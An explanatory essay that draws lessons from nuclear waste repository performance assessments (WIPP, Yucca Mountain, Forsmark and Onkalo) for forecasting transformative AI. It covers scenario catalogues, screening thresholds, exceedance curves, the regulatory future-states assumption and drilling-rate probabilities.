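# What nuclear waste repository assessments teach about forecasting transformative AI

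## Nuclear repositories, AI forecasts and the question they share

A deep geological repository is a mined facility, several hundred metres underground, for the permanent isolation of radioactive waste. To get a licence, the builder has to show that the closed repository will stay safe for between 10,000 and a million years, depending on the country's rules. Even the shortest of these periods is about twice as long as writing has existed, so the builder has to rely on calculation, geological evidence, expert judgment and assumptions about people who will not be born for hundreds of generations. Engineers, geologists, regulators and judges have argued since the 1970s about how to do this properly, and they have left an unusually full record of their arguments.

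AI forecasters face a similar problem. They estimate when AI might become capable enough to remake economies and governments, and what could follow, and other people already act on their estimates. Their field is young and has few settled procedures. Repository assessors have spent decades assigning probabilities to a future nobody can observe and defending them to regulators who can refuse a licence, so their experience is a natural place to look for methods and warnings.

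### Why some waste needs isolating for so long

Radioactive atoms decay at a fixed average rate. The half-life, *T*, is the time in which half of them decay, so the fraction left after a time *t* is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*T*. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which make young spent reactor fuel highly radioactive, have half-lives of about 30 years, so roughly a thousandth of them remains after 300 years, or ten half-lives. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three quarters of it remains after 10,000 years and about a thousandth after 240,000. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of a little over two million years, and iodine-129 has one of more than 15 million, so almost all of the iodine remains even at the end of a calculation that covers a million years.

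A substance with a long half-life decays slowly, so each gram gives off less radiation, and a long half-life alone does not make it dangerous. Iodine-129 worries assessors because it dissolves easily and travels with groundwater. Plutonium tends to cling to minerals, but it does serious harm if people inhale it. According to Birkholzer, Houseworth and Tsang's *Geologic Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste*, the fragments of split atoms produce most of the radioactivity in spent fuel for the first few hundred years, and heavy elements such as plutonium produce most of it after that.

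A repository puts several barriers between this material and the surface because any one of them may fail. The waste is a solid that dissolves slowly, such as ceramic fuel or glass. It sits in a canister that either resists corrosion, as copper does, or is thick enough to take a very long time to rust through. Many designs then pack clay around the canister to slow water and hold back whatever leaks. The last barrier is the rock, which Birkholzer and colleagues put at roughly 250 to 1,000 metres thick above the waste. Their premise is that a repository, unlike a warehouse, has to work without monitoring or guards, even if both continue for a while after closure.

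Groundwater is the main route by which buried waste can reach people. Water corrodes a canister, dissolves some of the waste and carries it through pores and cracks in the rock to an aquifer. The contaminated water may then come up in a spring or a well, where people drink it or irrigate crops with it. Some radioactive carbon can also escape as gas. Waste reaches the surface most quickly when a crew drilling for oil or water unknowingly bores into the repository, bypassing the barriers, and brings it straight up.

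### Who builds, who sets the standard and who licenses

In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) builds and runs repositories, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits on radiation or releases, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a repository for spent fuel meets those limits and should be licensed. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which takes only waste from the nuclear weapons programme, EPA both sets the standard and certifies compliance, and DOE must apply for recertification every few years with updated data. The state of New Mexico also regulates the hazardous chemicals in the same drums through a separate permit.

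In Sweden and Finland, the companies that produced the waste build the repositories. The Swedish builder is SKB, which belongs to the country's nuclear power plants. The national government decides whether to allow the project. According to SKB, the Land and Environment Court and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) then set the detailed conditions. SSM also writes the radiation safety rules. The Finnish builder is Posiva, owned by the power companies TVO and Fortum. Finland's nuclear energy legislation sets the safety requirements, and the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) judges whether Posiva meets them. The government can grant the licence only if STUK's opinion is favourable.

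### Four sites at the end of 2026

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 650 metres down in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and has taken waste since 1999. It holds transuranic waste, which is contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. Most of it is ordinary items such as gloves, lab coats and tools. The plant recently received its 15,000th shipment, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose...* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the state moved to revoke the plant's hazardous-waste permit to press the Department of Energy into clearing old drums from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plant keeps operating while the state drafts a new permit.

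In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in Nevada, as the only site DOE could study for storing the country's spent fuel and high-level waste. DOE planned tunnels about 300 metres below the surface and well above the water table, with room for 70,000 tonnes, but the site has never received any waste. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) describes the project as stalled, with spent fuel held in pools and dry casks at 80 sites and court judgments that have cost the government $12.2 billion. The Trump administration is now looking for other states willing to store the waste (Northey and Camacho, 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). Nevada Democrats have renewed their attempt to end the mountain's special status in law (Boger, 2026, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*).

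SKB broke ground in January 2025 for a repository at Forsmark, on the Swedish coast, about 500 metres deep in rock 1.9 billion years old. According to its *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*, SKB plans to deposit 6,000 canisters holding about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel, starting in the 2030s. The environmental permit became final in October 2025, when the Supreme Court let it stand, according to the host municipality, Östhammars kommun. SKB needs further approval from SSM to dig into the bedrock, and SSM sent out draft conditions for comment in February 2026.

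**Onkalo.** Finland has gone furthest with spent fuel. On 22 October 2026, Posiva announced that it had an operating licence for Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto. It is the first operating licence any country has granted for a spent-fuel repository. Construction had begun 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Disposal has not started, and World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) gives no opening date because the regulator, STUK, still has to inspect the plant and approve the final tests.

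WIPP is thus the only one of the four with waste in it, and that waste is transuranic rather than the spent fuel for which the other three were designed. This difference affects any lesson drawn from WIPP's success, because spent fuel gives off a lot of heat, which complicates how the surrounding rock and water behave, while transuranic waste gives off little.

### How builders argue that a repository is safe

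The central calculation, the performance assessment, estimates how much radioactivity a closed repository may release, how likely each release is, and how uncertain those estimates are. Analysts describe possible futures, give each a probability, and use computer models to calculate how fast the canisters would corrode, how much waste would dissolve, and where water would carry it. Many inputs are uncertain, so analysts run the models hundreds of times with different plausible values and look at the spread of results. WIPP's assessment is judged by the amount of radioactivity released, and Yucca Mountain's mainly by the yearly dose to a person living nearby.

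Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repository has a 99% chance of staying undisturbed and giving its neighbours a dose of 0.01 units, and a 1% chance of a disruption that gives them 1 unit. The average dose is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.02 units, and half of that comes from the unlikely disruption. Leaving the disruption out would halve the estimate, and putting its probability at 5% would roughly triple it. This is why so much of the disagreement over repositories concerns rare events, which a very careful model of the ordinary case cannot settle.

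A safety case is broader than a performance assessment. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and railways as well as for repositories. The performance assessment is usually the quantitative core of a repository's safety case, which also includes site investigations, laboratory experiments, evidence from old rocks and ancient metal, and the reasons for trusting the models.

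Some of the checking is very detailed. Scientists working for DOE have been running experiments to find out what chemical form plutonium will take under the conditions at WIPP, which affects how easily it dissolves. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, the agency rejected one set of results, from experiments with the iron mineral magnetite, for use in the performance assessment because the experiments did not match the accepted understanding of conditions in the repository. It also excluded some results from experiments with iron metal because the paperwork did not meet quality-assurance standards. In Finland, STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing Posiva's project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

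Repository assessments address two different kinds of question. The first is how rock, water and metal will behave. The chemistry of copper corrosion will be the same in 50,000 years, geologists can infer from the rock how groundwater moved during past ice ages, and researchers can heat a block of clay in an underground laboratory and observe what happens. The uncertainty may be large, but more measurement often reduces it.

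The other uncertainty is what people will do. Assessors need to know whether anyone will live near the site and drink from wells, whether they will drill, how deep, and whether they will know what is below. They also need to know whether people will be able to detect radiation or cure the cancers it causes. No experiment bears on these questions, and history is little help beyond a few centuries. Yet the answers go into the same calculation. Contaminated water a kilometre from a repository gives a dose only if somebody uses it, and at WIPP, where the salt is dry and closes up around the waste, nearly all the calculated releases come from future drilling. Regulators dealt with much of this by rule, for example by telling assessors to assume that future people live much as people do now. A performance assessment therefore mixes prediction and stipulation, and its final number does not show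 how much of each it contains.

### Transformative AI and AI timelines

Transformative AI means AI that would change society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution, however the technology works and whether or not it thinks as people do. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined level of capability. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by one year, 50% by a later one, and keep some probability for "never". Forecasters need to define that level carefully, because two people who seem to disagree about dates may have different events in mind. "AI that can do any job a remote worker can do" and "AI that has doubled the rate of economic growth" may be many years apart, since firms and governments take time to put a capability to use.

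People use long-range AI forecasts to decide what to do first. A company developing AI needs to estimate when its models could become dangerous so that it can have security and safeguards ready beforehand. A legislature has to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late. Funders and researchers have to judge which problems they can solve in time. A fifteen-year research programme makes little sense if transformative AI is likely in five years, but it may be the best option if transformative AI is forty years away. Investments in data centres and power stations, and plans for schooling and pensions, depend on similar estimates, though often nobody writes them down.

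### What makes the two comparable, and what does not

Both fields require decisions now about a future without a close precedent. No society has looked after a hazardous site for 10,000 years, so there is no record of how often that fails. Transformative AI has only two usual precedents, the industrial revolution and the spread of farming. Putting off the decision is also a choice with drawbacks, since American spent fuel stays in its pools and casks and AI developers keep training more capable systems. Both fields also combine physical or technical trends with human choices, which are harder to forecast. Trends in computing power and in the measured abilities of AI systems can be extrapolated with some discipline, as corrosion can. Predicting whether governments will restrict AI development or investors will lose patience with it is more like predicting who will drill in New Mexico in the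 year 7000.

Nobody alive will learn whether a repository assessment correctly predicted the dose or release thousands of years from now, so reviewers can judge only the reasoning behind it. New data can correct parts of an assessment, and regulators require such updates. Posiva, for example, must give STUK an updated long-term safety justification within ten years of receiving its licence. Many AI forecasts, by contrast, resolve within a few years, so forecasters' records can be checked. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of many events, such as an AI system passing a certain test by 2025, one can later see whether about 30% of them happened.

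The score measures skill at predicting next year's test results, which may be weak evidence of skill at predicting when AI will transform a country's economy or what that country's government will do about it. The transformation would happen only once, and most of the decisions that depended on the forecast would have been made before anyone could check it.

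## How repository assessors build scenarios

A performance assessment begins with a list of everything that might affect the repository. Assessors decide which items they can leave out and record why. They combine the remaining items into classes of similar futures, then plot the probabilities and calculated releases as a curve. The regulator compares this curve with legal limits.

WIPP is a good example of this procedure, because DOE has repeated it there many times. According to Rechard's *Assessing the Performance of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, four preliminary assessments preceded the 1996 assessment that persuaded EPA to certify the plant in 1998. DOE has updated the assessment for each recertification since, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL ACRSP Parameter Recommendations for the CRA-2026 Performance Assessment* (2025) proposes chemical inputs for the next update.

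### Compiling the catalogue

The catalogue lists features, events and processes, which assessors call FEPs. A layer of rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the slow dissolving of salt is a process. EPA's rules for WIPP require DOE to identify everything that may affect the repository over 10,000 years, state what it included in the calculation, and explain why it left out the rest.

*Scenario Development for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Compliance Certification Application*, by Galson, Swift and colleagues, describes how DOE started with nine lists that the Swedish nuclear regulator had already pooled. The lists came from Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and two international agencies, and ranged from 29 to 305 items. Much of the difference probably comes from how finely each team divided the subject. One British list, for example, has separate entries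 for hydrogen from corroding structural steel, container steel, waste steel, aluminium and several other metals.

EPA's *Technical Support Document for Section 194.32* (1998) reproduces the pooled list of about 1,200 entries, which include houseplants, tree sap, smoking, a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles and a cure for cancer. Entries that seem strange can still be relevant. A cure for cancer, for example, would make the same dose of radiation less harmful.

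The Department of Energy (DOE) cut the list to about 900 items in a draft and 237 in the 1996 application. Most of this was tidying, according to its *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019). DOE merged nine entries about contaminated air, including smoking, showers and household dust, into one called "inhalation". It removed copper canisters from the list because WIPP has none.

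It also excluded mistakes in building, operating and closing the plant, on the grounds that it has quality-control procedures to prevent them. This is a weaker reason. In February 2014, a drum that workers at Los Alamos had packed with the wrong kind of cat litter burst underground, and WIPP stopped taking waste for almost three years. The accident shows that the procedures can fail, although an accident during operations is different from a release thousands of years after closure.

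### Deciding what to leave out

DOE could screen out an item if a regulation excluded it, if it was too improbable, or if it would make too little difference. Its reasons fill several hundred pages.

DOE excluded many of the human items, including changes in farming, land use and technology, because EPA regulations required it to assume that society stays as it is. When DOE had several grounds for excluding an item, it preferred the regulatory one, so the record often does not show whether the item would have mattered.

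For improbable items, EPA set a threshold of one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or a yearly probability of 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million). Yucca Mountain had the same threshold, and EPA restated it as a yearly figure in 2008, when it extended that site's compliance period to a million years. The restatement matters because an event at the yearly threshold has only a 0.01% chance of happening in 10,000 years but about a 1% chance in a million. Small differences near the threshold can also have large effects on an assessment. Experts put the yearly probability of a volcanic intrusion at Yucca Mountain slightly above 10⁻⁸, so DOE had to model one.

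The threshold has been applied less exactly than it is stated. Galson and colleagues acknowledge that DOE could not estimate a meaningful probability for most of the items it screened out as improbable, so it argued qualitatively instead. If a type of natural event had left no trace in the Delaware Basin, the geological region around WIPP, DOE treated its probability as zero. To get a nonzero probability, it would have had to count events across a much larger area with different geology.

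This argument is reasonable, though a clean record cannot establish that the probability is exactly zero. The salt at WIPP is about 250 million years old. If an event has not happened in *T* years, a common statistical rule puts the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate at about 3/*T*. For the WIPP salt, that is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, just above the threshold. This bound is for the whole basin, which covers thousands of times the area of the repository, so the bound at the repository is far lower for an event that does only local damage. The calculation assumes that the rate has been steady and that the rocks would have preserved the evidence.

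The third ground, low consequence, allows DOE to omit an item if the final results would barely change without it. Heat from radioactive decay is an example, because transuranic waste gives off so little. DOE may also omit a helpful process that is hard to model, which raises the calculated releases.

Screening decisions can change. When DOE reviewed its 245 items for the 2019 recertification, it updated the entries for 84 and changed its decision on four. It had previously left out radiolysis, in which radiation splits the water in brine and produces gas, because it judged the effect too small to matter. DOE added radiolysis to the calculation after new analyses showed that it contributed a noticeable share of the gas. EPA (2025) found that DOE had not updated several of the natural items with new information, such as underground data that industry had collected since 1996, although EPA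 expected few if any decisions to change as a result.

### Turning the remaining items into scenarios

DOE's screening in 1996 left 88 items, a little over a third of the catalogue. Of these, 67 describe the repository when nobody disturbs it, and the other 21 concern future mining and deep drilling. No disruptive natural event was likely enough to keep, so in all of WIPP's disruptive scenarios, people cause the disruption.

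In a repository assessment, a scenario is a class of similar futures, such as "someone drills into the waste at least once". The classes must not overlap and must together cover every combination of the events considered, so that their probabilities add up to one. With *n* events that either happen or do not, there are 2ⁿ classes. Tierney (1991), in *Combining Scenarios in a Calculation of the Overall Probability Distribution*, worked with four events: drilling into the repository, mining, water wells, and a pocket of brine underneath. These gave 16 classes, of which Tierney expected only five to need a release calculation. Tierney thought that investigators had accepted some of the ideas behind this method uncritically and without writing them down, and tried to give those ideas a proper mathematical basis.

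In the undisturbed case of the 1996 application, the salt creeps inward and closes around the waste. A little brine seeps in and corrodes the steel, producing hydrogen, while microbes may break down paper and plastic and produce other gases. The gas pushes back against the salt and can drive some brine outwards. Magnesium oxide, which DOE places with the waste, makes the brine less able to dissolve plutonium. The models predicted no release at the surface in this case, and an insignificant one underground.

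The simplest drilling case, which DOE calls E2, is a borehole that goes through the waste without meeting pressurised brine. The drill bit grinds up a cylinder of waste as wide as itself, and drilling fluid carries the pieces to the surface along with material it washes off the sides of the hole. High gas pressure in the repository can force up more waste and contaminated brine. The crew eventually plugs the hole, but the plugs decay, and brine may then rise slowly into the rock above.

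In the E1 case, the borehole continues into the formation below the salt and strikes pressurised brine. The brine adds little to what this first borehole brings up, because brine that rushes straight up a hole hardly mixes with the waste. Later boreholes cause the problem. In the combined case, E1E2, two or more boreholes enter the same group of waste rooms and at least one reaches the brine, so brine can flow from one hole, through the waste, and out of another. Neither E1 nor E2 includes this route by itself, so DOE had to model the combination separately.

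Mining could make the ground subside and crack the Culebra, the most permeable rock layer above the repository, so that contaminated groundwater would move faster. DOE modelled mining alone and combined with each drilling case.

The probabilities of these scenarios came from different kinds of evidence. EPA set the chance of mining by rule at 1 in 100 per century, which gives roughly a 60% chance over 10,000 years after allowing for early centuries with guards and markers. For the drilling rate, EPA told DOE to project the region's historical rate forward. The application put the chance that a borehole through the waste would also hit brine at 0.08, based on a statistical analysis of where drillers had found brine before.

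### The exceedance curve

The Department of Energy's *Containment Requirements* (1996), the chapter of the application that covers this calculation, treats 57 inputs as uncertain, including the permeability of rock and the solubility of plutonium. The department drew 100 sets of values for them, ran the models with each set, and repeated this twice, for 300 sets in all.

Each set of inputs produces one complementary cumulative distribution function, or exceedance curve. For any release size *R*, the curve gives the probability that the total release over 10,000 years will be larger than *R*. It slopes downwards, since a large release is never more likely than a smaller one. If class *i* has probability *pᵢ*, and *Gᵢ*(*R*) is the chance of exceeding *R* when that class occurs, then the height of the curve is

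*G*(*R*) = *p₁G₁*(*R*) + *p₂G₂*(*R*) + *p₃G₃*(*R*) + …

Each curve therefore reflects chance events, such as whether and where somebody drills, and the 300 curves differ from one another because the assessors are uncertain about the rock, the waste and the chemistry.

EPA measures releases in units that account for how hazardous each substance is. For each million curies of long-lived transuranic waste in the repository, EPA sets a limit of 100 curies for plutonium, 10 for thorium-230 and 10,000 for technetium-99. Assessors divide the release of each substance by its limit and add the results. If a repository holds three million curies of this waste, the limits are 300 curies for plutonium and 30 for thorium-230. A release of 30 curies of plutonium and 3 of thorium-230 counts as 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2 units.

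WIPP must have less than a one in 10 chance of releasing more than 1 unit, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of releasing more than 10 units. An invented repository with three scenario classes shows how these limits work.

| Scenario class | Probability of the class | Chance of exceeding 1 unit, if it occurs | Chance of exceeding 10 units, if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drilling | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
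| Drilling that misses brine | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drilling that meets brine | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The chance of exceeding 1 unit is 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.024, well under the limit of 0.1. The chance of exceeding 10 units is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, just under the limit of 0.001, so the repository passes. If the true chance of drilling into brine, the least likely class, were 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the chance of drilling that misses it were 0.27, the chance of exceeding 1 unit would rise only to 0.0285. But the chance of exceeding 10 units would rise to 0.0012, and the repository would fail.

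The real WIPP is further below the limits. All 300 curves in the 1996 application were within both limits, and their average depended mostly on solid waste that drillers would bring directly to the surface. Groundwater contributed less than a millionth of a unit.

A more recent test came when DOE asked to add two replacement panels, or groups of waste rooms. In DOE's calculation, the average curve gave a one-in-10 chance of exceeding 0.061 units and a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 0.54. EPA disagreed with several of DOE's inputs and reran the models with its own values for plutonium chemistry, the amount of steel and the drilling rate. The two figures rose roughly fourfold, to 0.26 and 1.97, but were still only about a quarter and a fifth of the limits, and EPA approved the panels. This is useful evidence because the repository still met the limits after a critical reviewer changed the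 inputs. However, the rerun did not test the catalogue, which was the same in both organisations' calculations.

The largest changes in estimated releases come from both physical and human inputs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Summary of Changes to WIPP Performance Assessment* (2024) attributes the higher releases in a study of a 19-panel repository mainly to a higher drilling rate, a new waste inventory and a new model of how salt closes around the waste, and much less to the repository's larger size. The Department of Energy (DOE, 2024) also tried higher drilling rates. Above 0.035 boreholes per square kilometre per year, more than twice the rate EPA later used, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval crossed the first limit, but the average curve did not. DOE pointed out that regulators judge WIPP by the average.

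### Main scenarios and "what if" cases in Sweden and Finland

The Swedish and Finnish builders instead start their scenarios from a detailed account of how the repository should develop, then look at departures from it.

In its 2011 assessment for Forsmark, SKB based the main scenario on a repeat of the last 120,000-year glacial cycle, with a variant for a longer warm period. It then asked how each function that keeps the waste in place could fail. A copper canister, for example, might corrode through, collapse under the weight of an ice sheet, or shear in an earthquake. SKB included any route to failure that it could not rule out in its estimate of risk. Swedish rules limit that risk to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of serious harm for people in the most exposed group.

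SKB also calculated the effects of some failures that it considered impossible or had no reason to expect, such as large holes in the canisters from the start. These "what if" cases show how much protection the remaining barriers give, and SKB left them out of the total risk. Swedish guidance also excludes human intrusion, the type of event that dominates WIPP's curve, from that total.

Finland's regulator, STUK, asks for a base scenario in which the barriers perform as intended, apart from occasional defects. It also asks for variants in which one or more barriers perform worse, and for scenarios with unlikely disruptive events. Posiva included a canister with an undetected hole in the base scenario of its 2012 assessment. DOE did nearly the opposite when it removed construction errors from the list.

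The Nordic approach makes it easier to see what each barrier contributes, and assessors can study a failure without first inventing a probability for it. But readers have to judge how seriously to take a pessimistic case that has no probability. WIPP's method gives a clear pass or fail, but the result depends on assessors having found all the important scenarios and given them sensible probabilities.

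### Can a catalogue ever be complete?

No one can prove that a list contains everything that might happen. The probabilities of the scenario classes add up to one only because the assessors divide up the events they thought of, so an event that nobody listed has, in effect, a probability of zero. In the invented example, the chance of exceeding 10 units was 0.0008 and the limit was 0.001. A missing event with a 0.0002 chance of causing such a release would raise the total to the limit.

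Screening can cause a similar problem even when an item is on the list. Ten separate events could each release more than 10 units and each have a probability just below the threshold of one in 10,000. Their combined probability would be almost one in 1,000, which is the entire allowance. Reviewers therefore need to check whether assessors have divided one significant hazard into several small ones.

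Assessors usually answer first that their lists have many authors. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, has combined national lists into a shared database, so one team's oversight is unlikely to go unnoticed. WIPP's list has also changed little, from 237 items in 1996 to 235 in 2004 and 245 from 2009 to 2019. But the nine original lists came from specialists in a few countries, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s, who read one another's work. Their agreement is good evidence against individual carelessness but much weaker evidence against a mistake that the whole field shares.

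Outside review is a better safeguard, because some of the reviewers wanted to find faults. New Mexico's attorney general and several groups critical of the project commented on DOE's list, EPA reviewed each of the roughly 240 final items, and the National Academies examined the scenarios and the performance assessment. Members of the public raised further possibilities before certification. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998) responds to comments about drilling with air instead of mud, injecting fluid into nearby oil fields, and injecting carbon dioxide.

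Galson and colleagues say that all this review produced no fundamentally new items or scenarios, only more detail about some human activities and their consequences. They were describing work done for DOE and had a stake in the answer. The word "fundamentally" also makes the original list sound more complete than it was. The list covered air drilling in a sense, because it included drilling, but a different technique could bring up a different amount of waste.

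Assessors can't claim that any list of what could go wrong is complete, so they also use bounding cases, which assume damage without specifying its cause.

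## How regulators held future society constant

Every disruptive scenario in WIPP's calculation begins with somebody drilling or mining, so the result depends on how often people will do that over 10,000 years. In the early 1990s, panels of experts tried to forecast that rate. EPA then gave up on forecasting society and told assessors what to assume.

### What Congress asked

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress ordered EPA to write a separate standard for Yucca Mountain, based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. Congress asked the Academy three questions, two of them about people breaking into the repository: whether guards and other continuing oversight could be relied on to prevent it, and whether anyone could make "scientifically supportable predictions" of the probability that people would breach the barriers within 10,000 years.

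In 1995 the Academy's committee concluded that nobody could reliably estimate how often people will drill into a repository at Yucca Mountain. A forecaster would have to know which materials people will value, how they will search for them, and whether they will notice what they have hit. The committee pointed out that a century earlier most Americans lived by farming, and nobody had the technology to pump water from as deep as it lies at Yucca Mountain. Remote sensing might one day make exploratory drilling unnecessary. The committee also saw no basis in experience for relying on any institution for more than a few centuries.

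It was much more confident about the geology, and judged that assessors could put usable bounds on the effects of climate, earthquakes and volcanoes at Yucca Mountain for about a million years.

The committee therefore advised EPA to choose the human scenario itself, through public rulemaking, and have DOE test the repository against it. If DOE chose the scenario, people would suspect it of picking one that gave the answer it wanted. The committee also advised prescribing a single scenario rather than a long list, because with a list, DOE and its regulators would have to claim that it covered every reasonable future.

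The committee objected to calculating the full risk from intrusion, which is the frequency of intrusion multiplied by its consequences. Assessors can calculate the consequences of a specified borehole moderately well, but they can't calculate the risk if the frequency is unknowable. The committee recommended calculating only the consequences and keeping them out of the main risk estimate. It called the result a "conditional risk", meaning the risk if the specified intrusion happens.

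### The future-states assumption at WIPP

EPA had taken a similar view of prediction a few months earlier in its draft rules for WIPP, *Criteria for the Certification and Determination of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Compliance* (1995). The agency called it "fruitless" to predict technology and behaviour over 10,000 years. It acknowledged that assuming an unchanging society looks highly anomalous, since change is the one constant in human history, but proposed to use present conditions anyway "because it has no better choices" and because people can at least check what present conditions are.

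The future-states assumption in the final rule, 40 CFR 194.25, requires DOE to assume that conditions will stay as they are when it prepares its application, except those related to geology, groundwater or climate. For those three, DOE must document the effects of possible changes. Under this rule, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Future States Assumptions* (2009), population density and land ownership around WIPP, for example, are assumed to stay the same for 10,000 years.

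The rule removed 16 items from WIPP's catalogue. Eight are underground activities: tunnelling, building underground facilities, archaeological digs, storing oil or gas, disposing of liquid waste, drilling for geothermal energy, dissolving potash out of the rock, and mining for minerals other than potash. Three are changes in crop farming, ranching and fish farming. Another three are greenhouse warming, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. The last two are changes in land use and a single entry for "demographic change, urban developments, and technological developments", which would cover most of the history of the past 10,000 years.

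EPA held future society constant because it had found no acceptable method for predicting society, science or language, whereas established methods could make plausible predictions about rock, water and climate. EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 25 Future State Assumptions*, the agency's review of the 2004 application, describes the aim as avoiding "unverifiable and unbounded speculation". It also lists 16 excluded items, one of which differs from DOE's later list. EPA lists solution mining for other resources, while DOE lists ordinary mining for them.

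The rule allows climate to change, so it is awkward that DOE included natural changes in rainfall and temperature but left out greenhouse warming, which it treated as a human characteristic. The exclusion probably matters little at WIPP, where groundwater contributes almost nothing to the calculated releases. It would be harder to defend at a site where radioactive material would reach people mainly through groundwater.

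### How much drilling, and what kind

A society that doesn't change would still drill, so EPA also had to specify what kind of drilling to assume. Its final rules make inadvertent drilling for resources the most severe intrusion that DOE must consider, which excludes deliberate excavation and war, among other things. EPA explained in the draft that it wanted assessors to concentrate on realistic events that a better site, design or warning system could address. The draft left out mining, but the final rules added it at the fixed probability described earlier.

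DOE must assume that future drillers will use the methods now common in the Delaware Basin. It does not have to analyse what they do with a hole afterwards, such as injecting fluid to force out more oil. It may assume that guards and other active controls will prevent drilling for at most 100 years after closure.

The drilling rate is the basin's average over the 100 years before each application. It counts boreholes for oil, gas, potash and sulfur deeper than 2,150 feet (655 metres), which was then taken as the repository's depth (U.S. Department of Energy, 2000). Shallower holes cannot reach the waste directly.

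Holding the drilling rate constant implies that the oil never runs out. EPA anticipated this objection and argued that when one resource is exhausted, people may start drilling for another. It preferred a constant rate to guesses about which resources would matter. This sensibly avoids a dispute that nobody could settle, but it gives no reason to think that the next resource would need as many holes as oil.

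The 1995 draft proposed averaging the drilling rate over the past 50 years, with a minimum of 25 and a maximum of 62.5 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years. EPA had estimated that range for salt formations in general, using drilling data from the 48 contiguous states as a rough guide. The final rules dropped both limits and extended the averaging period to 100 years. In a basin where drilling has grown, the longer period lowers the average, by about half if nearly all the holes date from the last 50 years.

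### From a drilling rate to a probability

In its 1996 application, DOE counted about 10,800 deep boreholes in a basin of about 23,100 square kilometres. That is 0.47 boreholes per square kilometre per century, or 47 per square kilometre over 10,000 years.

EPA's rules place future boreholes at random in time and space, which makes drilling a Poisson process. In such a process, events happen independently at a constant average rate. If *λ* is the rate per square kilometre per year, *A* the area of the target and *t* the time in years, the expected number of hits is

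*μ* = *λAt*

and the probability of exactly *k* hits is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

The rooms that hold WIPP's waste cover about an eighth of a square kilometre. If guards prevent drilling for the first 100 years and markers are assumed to have no effect, drilling can happen in the remaining 9,900 years. At a rate of 0.0047 boreholes per square kilometre per year, the expected number of boreholes into the waste is 0.0047 × 0.125 × 9,900, or about 5.8. The chance of none is *e*^(−5.8), about 0.3%. The first borehole comes, on average, about 1,700 years after the guards leave.

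Under EPA's rules, intrusion at WIPP is almost certain. The chance of exactly one borehole is about 1.8%, and the chance of two or more is about 98%, so DOE could not ignore the combined case, E1E2. If each borehole has a 0.08 chance of striking brine, as the application assumed, the expected number of brine strikes is 0.46, and the chance of at least one is about 37%.

DOE recalculates the rate for every recertification. The table gives the rounded rates from DOE's applications, with the same formula and area applied to each.

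| Application | Deep boreholes per km² per 10,000 years | Expected boreholes into the waste | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 47 | 5.8 | 1 in 340 |
| 2004 | 52 | 6.4 | 1 in 620 |
| 2009 | 59 | 7.3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2014 | 67 | 8.3 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2019 | 99 | 12.3 | 1 in 210,000 |

The rate that was supposed to apply for 10,000 years more than doubled in 23 years. By 2014 it had passed the maximum that EPA had proposed in 1995. Each application followed the rule, because each used the record up to its own date. But when a quantity is growing, its average over the past century is below its present value, so a forecast that holds that average constant will be too low from the first day.

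The U.S. Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) lists 1,174 wells completed across the basin in the year to August 2023. If all were deep enough to count toward the drilling rate, that year's rate was about 0.051 wells per square kilometre, equivalent to 510 per square kilometre over 10,000 years and roughly five times the 2019 rate. It also exceeds 0.035, the rate above which the upper end of the confidence interval crossed EPA's first release limit in the department's tests.

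That pace is also a poor forecast, because an oil boom will not last 10,000 years and the 510 wells per square kilometre it implies would be absurd for any known oilfield. A century's average may prove too high over the whole compliance period, even though it is far too low now. The rate matters less to WIPP's licence than these swings suggest, because the calculated releases are well below the limits. For a repository closer to its limits, the choice between a 50-year and a 100-year average could decide whether it is licensed. DOE changed how it calculates the rate following EPA's review of the 2019 application, so later figures may not be strictly comparable.

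### Yucca Mountain's prescribed person and borehole

At Yucca Mountain, EPA used dose as the main measure, so it had to specify who receives the dose. The Academy's committee agreed that this should be someone with normal habits who lives where exposure is likely to be high, but its members disagreed about how to choose that person. Most wanted to estimate statistically where people would farm, using soil, slope, depth to water and similar data. The alternative was to assume a subsistence farmer who always lives near the most contaminated water and uses it for all drinking and crops.

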